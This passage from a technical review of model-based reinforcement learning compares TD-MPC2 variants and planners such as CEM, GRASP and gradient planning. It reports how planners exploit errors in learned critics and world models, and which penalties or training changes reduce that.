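The penalty greatly reduced the overestimate on all four tasks in the table above. With the penalty, the average return after two million steps was more than double TD-MPC2's across the locomotion tasks for the 61-dimensional humanoid. The average gain was slight on seven tasks from DeepMind Control, a standard set of simulated bodies. That gain came from the dog, and there was no clear gain for a humanoid with 21 joint commands.

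Lin and colleagues also tried a β of 0.05 and pure cloning of the planner, with no critic term. All three versions did about equally well on the trotting dog and the running humanoid. The policy network apparently didn't need the critic's gradient, because the planner was already using the critic to improve the actions. Offline, a purely cloned policy would only have matched the performance in the data.

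### Where the gain disappears

Chang and colleagues reran TD-M(PC)² and two related methods, BMPC and BOOM, with ten seeds each. BMPC trains the policy network only to imitate the planner and regularly replans for old states to refresh its targets. BOOM combines the critic's objective with a term that favours the planner's actions. The table gives scores after one million steps. In the Gym column, a score of 1 matches TD3, and the other columns show return divided by 1,000.

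| Method | Gym | DeepMind Control | Humanoid without hands | Humanoid with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| TD-M(PC)² | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| BMPC | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| BOOM | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

The doubling held up for the humanoid with hands. The penalty made the same robot do worse without hands, and it made almost no difference on DeepMind Control. The gain on Gym is within the uncertainty of the scores.

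Chang and colleagues suggest that the planner is a poor target because its choices change quickly. Over intervals of 1,000 training steps, the planner's actions changed much more than the policy network's. Their method, MRS.Q, leaves the policy unconstrained and takes the lowest of ten critics' estimates, both in the training target and at the end of each planned sequence. Using the same minimum in TD-MPC2 raised its score by 0.11 on the humanoid with hands, half the gain from the penalty, and did not lower the average on any of the four benchmarks. MRS.Q's larger lead on Gym is also partly due to MR.Q, which scored 1.46 there without planning.

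Cloning the planner involves a trade-off between old actions and untested ones. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) notes that TD-M(PC)² and BOOM pull the policy towards actions the agent took, which may be out of date. BMPC's refreshed targets are current, but the agent never executes them, so nothing corrects the errors they exploit. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) keeps the penalty from TD-M(PC)² but also changes the critic's target and the value at the end of the plan, because it treats the policy as only one place where the mismatch enters.

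A bell curve may also be the wrong shape for the copy. Ye and Elsheikh (2026), in *DPMPC*, point out that repeated searches from one state can settle on quite different good actions, as the demonstrators did at the mug. They split the critic's error into two parts:

estimate − planner's value = (estimate − policy's value) + (policy's value − planner's value)

Better critic training reduces only the part in the first bracket. The part in the second disappears when the policy matches the planner. On the running humanoid after two million steps, the critic's error relative to the planner's return was 76% for BMPC and 29% for BOOM, which both use Gaussian policies. It was 7% for DPMPC, which trains a diffusion policy (closely related to a flow policy) on several stored searches per state. Matching the planner closely wasn't enough by itself. In tests on a running dog, weighting all the planner's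 actions equally instead of favouring the better ones slowed learning and lowered the final return.

### Restricting the planner instead

One can also keep the policy as it is and stop the search from moving so far. Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization*, first bound the harm from the mismatch. If a target uses the planner's action where training used another policy's, the two targets differ by at most

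γ × largest |Q| × √(2 × largest KL divergence between the two policies)

With values up to 1 and a divergence of 0.02, the difference can reach 0.2.

The paper that introduced MBDPO tracked two quantities on online tasks. Cross TD error is the critic's TD error on trajectories when the actions come from a policy other than the one used in its training. Action drift is the average log ratio between the probabilities that the search and the policy network give to the same planned actions. TD-MPC2's drift stayed large and erratic throughout training on eight tasks, and its cross TD error was higher than MBDPO's on most tasks.

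MBDPO replaces the sampling planner with a diffusion policy over action sequences. During training, it samples candidate sequences around a partly denoised one, runs them through the world model and moves towards their average, with higher weights for better scores. A network learns these moves, so the agent needs no search when it acts. Each score also includes a penalty −ηE, where E is a learned function that is low for actions similar to those in the buffer for that state. Training E to distinguish the recorded action from actions recorded in other states makes −E approximate the log probability of the behaviour policy, up to a constant that depends on the state.

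With this penalty, drift approached zero after about a million steps, partly because MBDPO has no separate planner. The paper also uses one symbol for both the policy network and the mixture of past policies in the buffer. In TD-MPC2 the planner fills the buffer, so the two differ, and Lin and colleagues trace the overestimation to that difference.

The best evidence on the penalty comes from varying η on a fixed dataset covering 80 tasks. Without the penalty, and so with no constraint towards recorded behaviour, MBDPO scored 75.3, against 57.1 for TD-MPC2. It did better with η between 0.3 and 1, and fell below 70 at η = 5, where the policy mostly copied the data. The lead over TD-MPC2 narrowed as the networks grew from 1.7 million to 340 million parameters, perhaps because a more accurate model makes an unrestricted search safer. Cheng and colleagues did not compare MBDPO with TD-M(PC)²,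 BMPC or BOOM, or test it on the 61-dimensional humanoid.

### Planning with the critic's gradient

If the critic fits the actions near the policy, a planner might follow its gradient instead of sampling hundreds of sequences. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) takes five sequences from the policy network, mixes in a little of the previous plan, and moves each one by a single gradient step on the planning score. It subtracts a small penalty where the critics disagree, then executes the first action of the best sequence. This takes 15 model evaluations per decision, compared with 9,216 for TD-MPC2's planner. The gradient passes through the dynamics model, so the step can raise the score through errors in that model as well as in the critic.

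They tested this planner on trained TD-MPC2 and BMPC agents. The table gives average returns. The humanoid rows cover seven tasks and leave out a reaching task, whose returns are in the thousands and would dominate the average.

| Agent and tasks | Policy network alone | Sampling planner | Gradient planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, DeepMind Control | 367 | 657 | 433 |
| TD-MPC2, humanoid with hands | 34 | 150 | 40 |
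| BMPC, DeepMind Control | 706 | 711 | 725 |
| BMPC, humanoid with hands | 187 | 289 | 377 |

On the humanoid, the gradient step barely helped TD-MPC2, but it doubled the return of BMPC's policy and beat the sampling planner. This suggests that training a policy to match the planner also makes the critic's gradient more useful near that policy's actions. But the difference could also come from BMPC starting the search from better actions or using a different kind of critic. On DeepMind Control, neither planner improved much on BMPC's policy, which had already learned most of what the search could add.

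The gradient step accounted for most of the gain on the reaching task that the table omits. BMPC's policy alone scored 2,117, choosing the best of five unmodified sequences scored 2,362, and adding the gradient step raised the score to 4,348. Removing the penalty for disagreement barely changed this result. When Spieler and Behnke added the same penalty to TD-MPC2's sampling planner, TD-MPC2's score on the task fell from 5,037 to 399.

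They also examined the critics on a running dog. TD-MPC2 overestimated early in training and underestimated later, so the persistent overestimation that Lin and colleagues found does not always occur. A version of TD-MPC2 trained without a planner had small value errors but poor returns. When its critic evaluated the much better trajectories of BMPC's policy, it assigned nearly the same low value to all of them. A critic can thus be accurate for its own weak policy and still not help a planner find better actions. The critic from ordinary TD-MPC2, whose sampling planner had explored more widely, estimated the values of those trajectories much more accurately.

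Using the gradient planner throughout training had a similar drawback. It matched the sampling planner on simpler tasks, but its final performance was lower on high-dimensional ones such as the running dog. Five candidates close to the policy keep the mismatch small, but they also yield less data about actions the policy hasn't learned.

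## What happens when action sequences are optimised through a learned world model?

A planner can also work without a critic. If the task is to reach a state shown in a goal image, the planner uses the world model to predict where a sequence of actions would lead, then scores the sequence by the distance between the predicted final state and the goal. The errors the optimiser can exploit are then mainly in the predicted dynamics.

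### The gradient through a rollout

An encoder turns the current camera image into a vector z₁ and the goal image into a vector z_goal. The world model f predicts each vector from the previous one and an action, so z₂ = f(z₁, a₁), z₃ = f(z₂, a₂), and so on up to z_end. This chain of predictions is called a rollout. The planner looks for actions that minimise

planning loss = ‖z_end − z_goal‖²

Gradient-based planning starts from a random action sequence and updates all the actions together by gradient descent on this loss. By the chain rule, the gradient for one action is the product of the final mismatch, the model's derivatives with respect to the state at every later step, and the model's derivative with respect to that action.

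Suppose the state is a single number, and each step multiplies it by 1.2 and adds the action. In a 50-step plan, the first action affects the final state about 7,600 times as much as the last action does. If the model has learned 1.26 instead of 1.2, an error of 5%, it overestimates the first action's effect by a factor of 11. In a five-step plan, the same error makes the estimate only 22% too large. The training loss compares predicted states with recorded ones and has no term for the derivatives of the final state with respect to the actions, much as a critic's loss has no term for the critic's slope.

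Predictions also get worse as the rollout gets longer. The model is usually trained to predict one step ahead from a recorded state, but in a rollout it predicts from its own previous output. If the dynamics multiply the existing error by 1.2 at each step and the model adds a new error of 0.01, the total error is 0.07 after five steps and 4.7 after 25.

Long rollouts are hard to optimise even when the model is exact. Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* for linear dynamics in which one direction expands by a factor λ per step. The curvature of the planning loss then grows at least in proportion to λ²ᵀ, where T is the number of steps. With λ = 1.2, going from 5 to 50 steps raises this lower bound by a factor of about 13 million, and gradient descent needs a correspondingly smaller step size to remain stable.

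### The model-simulator gap

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Parthasarathy, Kalra et al., 2025) compared gradient planning with the cross-entropy method (CEM). Like TD-MPC2's planner, CEM samples many action sequences, refits a bell curve to the best ones and repeats. It then executes the mean of the final curve. Both planners used DINO-WM, a world model that works on features from a large pretrained image network. The tasks were Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a goal position, PointMaze, where it steers a ball through a maze, and Wall, where it goes through a door between two rooms.

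The researchers also ran the planned actions in the simulator and compared the result with the model's prediction. They call the difference the model-simulator gap. On 50 PointMaze trajectories, the gap widened as gradient planning went on but hardly changed under CEM.

They tried two ways of retraining the model. One runs the gradient planner, executes its plans in the simulator and trains the model on what actually happened, which is the kind of correction an online agent gets for its critic. The other needs no simulator. It changes each recorded state and action slightly, in the direction that most increases the model's prediction error, and trains the model to predict the recorded next state anyway:

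minimise over the model, for the worst small δ and δ′: ‖f(z + δ, a + δ′) − z′‖²

The table shows success rates in percent over 50 trajectories per task. Every method replanned after each model step.

| Task | Gradient, original model | Gradient, trained on planner rollouts | Gradient, adversarial training | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
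| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Two-joint arm | 42 | – | 76 | 66 |

Adversarial training let gradient planning match or outperform CEM in less than a tenth of the computing time. It also narrowed the gap and removed many local minima from the planning loss, while training on planner rollouts did neither. The first version of the paper presented both methods as improvements, but a later revision calls training on rollouts ineffective and concludes that data coverage is not necessarily the cause of the gap.

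That conclusion seems too strong. The extra training was a single pass over 500 to 6,000 rollouts, and after retraining the planner can find new errors in places the rollouts didn't reach. Adversarial training may also work mostly by making the model smoother, not more accurate. It trains the model to predict the same next state for slightly different actions, which in reality lead to slightly different states, so the model becomes smoother but somewhat less realistic. On Wall, larger perturbations of the state lowered success considerably.

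Lower prediction error doesn't always lead to better plans. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) split the error at the end of a rollout into a part shared by all candidate plans from the same start and a part that differs between them. The shared part dominated the total in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting only the part that differs ranked the candidates better, although it left more total error. An error common to every candidate does little harm to their ranking, just as a critic that is too high by the same amount everywhere still gives the right gradient.

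### Cutting the gradient through the states

Psenka and colleagues' planner, GRASP, avoids the long chain of derivatives by optimising guesses for the intermediate states and the actions together. It penalises any step where the model's prediction from one guessed state doesn't match the next. The model can then evaluate every step in parallel, and for linear dynamics the curvature no longer grows with the length of the plan.

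A planner that optimises guessed states along with actions can satisfy the model by changing the states imperceptibly, without finding useful actions. Researchers showed this by taking states far from the goal and moving each one slightly along the gradient. From each altered state, the model predicted that the agent would reach the goal in one step while doing nothing.

GRASP blocks this by treating the state that goes into the model as a constant during differentiation, so the gradient reaches only the actions and the predicted next state. Its loss is

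sum over steps of ‖f(s̄ₜ, aₜ) − sₜ₊₁‖² + γ × sum over steps of ‖f(s̄ₜ, aₜ) − goal‖²

where the bar marks the constant copy. Without the second sum, the plan would settle near whatever the current actions already do. The planner also adds noise to the guessed states, which helps it find routes around obstacles.

Cutting the gradient removes the model's state derivatives, and Psenka and colleagues prove that no differentiable loss can omit these and still have the exactly feasible plans as its minimisers. GRASP therefore switches briefly to ordinary gradient descent through the full rollout every 100 steps. On Push-T with a 40-step horizon, it succeeded in 59.0% of 500 trials, against 46.6% without the cut and 1.6% without the ordinary gradient descent. So the method still needs the unreliable gradient for its final adjustments.

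At 40 steps, CEM did slightly better than GRASP, at 61.4%, but took four times as long. At 50 steps, GRASP reached 43.4%, ordinary gradient planning 37.6% and CEM 30.2%. At 80 steps, all three were at about 10% or below. The paper describes these figures as success under the learned world model. If that means success was judged by the model's own predictions, the results show that GRASP is a better optimiser, but not that its plans would work in the simulator.

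### Why averaging protects a search

CEM's gap on PointMaze is probably small partly because CEM executes an average. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares CEM with NG, a planner that executes the single candidate with the best model score. The world model reads actions in blocks of five. The paper tests both planners with five independently sampled actions per block and with one action held for the whole block. The table covers 24 Push-T tasks, and a lower cost means a smaller distance to the goal.

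| Planner and actions | Predicted cost | Cost actually reached | Movements outside the training range | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, independent | 0.089 | 0.147 | 0% | 17 |
| CEM, held | 0.075 | 0.081 | 0.7% | 21 |
| NG, independent | 0.123 | 0.278 | 5.6% | 11 |
| NG, held | 0.132 | 0.535 | 35.4% | 6 |

Holding an action for five steps can move the agent a long way. NG's best-scoring held plans often moved it further than anything in the recordings, and their actual cost was four times the predicted cost. CEM searched the same held plans but rarely left the recorded range. CEM averages its good candidates, and if the scores of 30 candidates each depend partly on an independent peculiarity, averaging shrinks those peculiarities by a factor of about 5.5. The two planners also search differently, so averaging may not explain the whole difference.

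Holding the action otherwise helped CEM, cutting failures from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes across three world models and three tasks, without any change to the models. At least 55% of the original failures were therefore due to the search. The original planner's movements all stayed within the training range on the 24 tasks, so the gain came from finding better plans rather than avoiding unfamiliar ones.

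### When more search makes the plan worse

CEM averages its best candidates, but averaging can't remove an error they all share. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, ran CEM for 30 iterations and executed the current plan in the simulator after each one. On the Wall task with DINO-WM, success peaked at 0.56 after 11 iterations, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60, even though the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking.

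They call a plan adversarial when it succeeds in the model's prediction but fails in the simulator. Of the problems a planner solves at some iteration, its adversarial rate is the share that its final plan fails to solve. The table gives results for Wall and for two tasks with another world model, LeWM. In Cube, a robot arm moves a cube, and TwoRoom is another task with a door. None of these runs used replanning.

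| | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at the best iteration | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Success after 30 iterations | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Adversarial rate | 52% | 16% | 7% |
| Success with actions clipped to the recorded range | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Adversarial rate with clipping | 37% | 16% | 1% |

Clipping actions to the recorded range is the simplest way to keep them near the data, but it reduced the adversarial rate on Wall by less than a third. It did not reduce the rate on Cube, because only 3% of the actions there had left that range. Clipping also lowered success on Cube and TwoRoom.

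The researchers then tested how well different scores separate failed plans from successful ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The predicted cost reached 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted end to the nearest training example did no better, at 0.47 and 0.46. This is expected, because the search selects plans whose predicted end looks like the goal, and the goal is an ordinary state. Scores based on action size reached at most 0.63 on Wall and 0.56 on Cube.

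### Do the two studies disagree about PointMaze?

Tian and colleagues repeated their test on 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In one of the other six, PointMaze with DINO-WM and CEM, the planner solved all 50 problems, and its final plans still solved them all.

Parthasarathy and colleagues had found a growing gap on PointMaze with the same world model, but only under gradient planning. Tian and colleagues later ran only CEM on this task, so their results agree that CEM is reliable there but don't show how gradient planning performs.

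They seem to differ about CEM in general. CEM's reputation for tolerating model errors rests largely on tests with replanning, which hides many bad plans. On Wall, it reached 0.88 when each search stopped after 10 iterations and the agent could replan once. The 0.39 comes from a single plan after 30 iterations.

Wall's released recordings also have an unusual fault. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the images, but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both, with a normal validation loss, and underestimates by half how far an action changes the position. The search therefore chose actions that were too large. Averaging the candidates didn't prevent this, because every candidate could benefit from the same fault. When Tian and colleagues retrained the model on corrected positions, the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5% and success rose to 0.82. Other planners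 also had high rates, so the problem isn't confined to Wall, but the most extreme figures come from this data error.

### Checking a plan against its own prediction

The planner has chosen the actions, and the model has predicted the states. If the prediction is sound, it should be possible to work out the actions from the states. The round-trip check of Tian and colleagues trains a small network on recorded data to do this, then adds a penalty to the planning cost:

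cost of a plan = predicted distance to the goal + λ × average over blocks of ( actions read back from the predicted states − planned actions )²

The model predicts one state for every block of five actions, and many different blocks lead to the same state. For example, moving 2 units and then 0 can end in the same place as moving 1 and then 1. The check therefore compares only the sum of the five actions. On TwoRoom, a network that had to recover the individual actions did no better than guessing their mean, while one that only had to recover the sum was almost perfect.

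With the check, success after 30 iterations rose from 0.39 to 0.76 on Wall, from 0.64 to 0.79 on Cube and from 0.77 to 0.81 on TwoRoom. Planning took at most 3.1% longer. The result on Wall was close to the 0.82 that the model with corrected data achieved. With replanning, the check raised success on Cube from 0.70 to 0.81 but made almost no difference on Wall, at 0.89 against 0.88.

The penalty makes the search less sensitive to the model's errors. On Wall without the penalty, the true difference in cost between two candidates was 85% of the predicted difference at iteration 10, but only 44% at iteration 20. With the penalty, it was still 80% at iteration 20.

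Adding the penalty to an already sound planner sometimes lowered its success rate, from 1.00 to 0.92 on PointMaze and from 0.67 to 0.52 on Push-T with a third world model. The designer therefore has to measure the adversarial rate before adding it, which requires a simulator or a robot on which plans may fail. The network that recovers the actions is also learned and can make errors. When the search on Wall ran for 60 iterations instead of 30, success with the check dropped from 0.76 to 0.65, perhaps because the planner had begun to exploit the check as well.

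### Familiar actions in an unfamiliar sequence

The result on Cube shows a weakness in any penalty that scores each action separately. In the Push-T recordings, Yin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between neighbouring actions, because people and controllers rarely reverse direction suddenly. Suppose two neighbouring actions follow a joint normal distribution with that correlation, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The individual actions in the pairs (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally common, so a squared-distance penalty on each action gives both pairs the same score. But the second pair would be about 1,300 times rarer in the recordings, so a world model trained on them would have almost no examples like it, even though a planner is free to choose such pairs.

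A behaviour policy that depends on the state would detect some of these reversals, for instance if the state includes the arm's velocity. During planning, however, the model predicts every state after the first. Once a prediction is wrong, the policy evaluates the next action in a state the robot will never be in.

Penalising whole action chunks helps with this, but only within each chunk. A flow policy that generates a whole chunk at once from the real current state learns which actions go together. A proximal penalty towards that policy would be large for the pair (1, −1), provided that it measures probability and not just distance.

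Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, penalised unfamiliar trajectories directly. They added noise to short windows x of recorded states and actions and trained a network g to remove it. The planner then maximises

predicted return − α × sum over windows of ‖g(x) − x‖²

The network corrects a familiar window very little, so the penalty is small. In theory, the correction g(x) − x also points towards more common windows, so the penalty's gradient can pull a plan back towards the recorded data. The penalty covers states as well as actions, unlike a penalty on the policy alone.

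In one test, they planned 300 time steps for three valves on a simulated chemical reactor. Without the penalty, gradient planning produced abrupt valve movements, and the reactor's pressure exceeded its limit although the model had predicted it would not. With the penalty, the plan reached the production target much faster than the hand-designed controller, and the reactor stayed close to the model's predictions. The penalty was applied to windows of five consecutive measurements and valve settings, so it could detect an unfamiliar order of actions.

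The researchers compared optimisers on a simulated cheetah, using the same trained models. Gradient planning without the penalty failed completely, driving the simulator into unstable states. With the penalty, its average return was 12,796. CEM averaged 10,955 without the penalty and 12,967 with it, though the standard deviations were around 3,000. On a cart balancing a pole, where each action is a single number, the planners stayed within the data even without the penalty, so adding it made no noticeable difference.

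A designer can also start the search from actions like those in the training data, instead of changing the score. Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, show a Push-T case in which CEM found a plan with a lower predicted cost than the expert's actions, 4.40 against 4.75, but its largest action was 2.32 times the expert's. Their gradient planner, LEAP, starts from an action sequence proposed by a network trained on the recordings, takes up to ten optimisation steps, and clips the result to the allowed range. It also compares the predicted final state with a description of the goal state, such as object positions. LEAP's success rate averaged 94.8% over four tasks, compared with 77.5% for CEM. CEM had neither the proposal nor the goal description, so the comparison doesn't show how much the starting point contributed.

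During online training, a penalty on unfamiliar trajectories also discourages the agent from collecting new data. When Boney and colleagues used their penalty throughout training, the cheetah learned to run within a couple of episodes but stopped improving after about ten. It never reached the returns that an unpenalised CEM planner achieved after 300 episodes.
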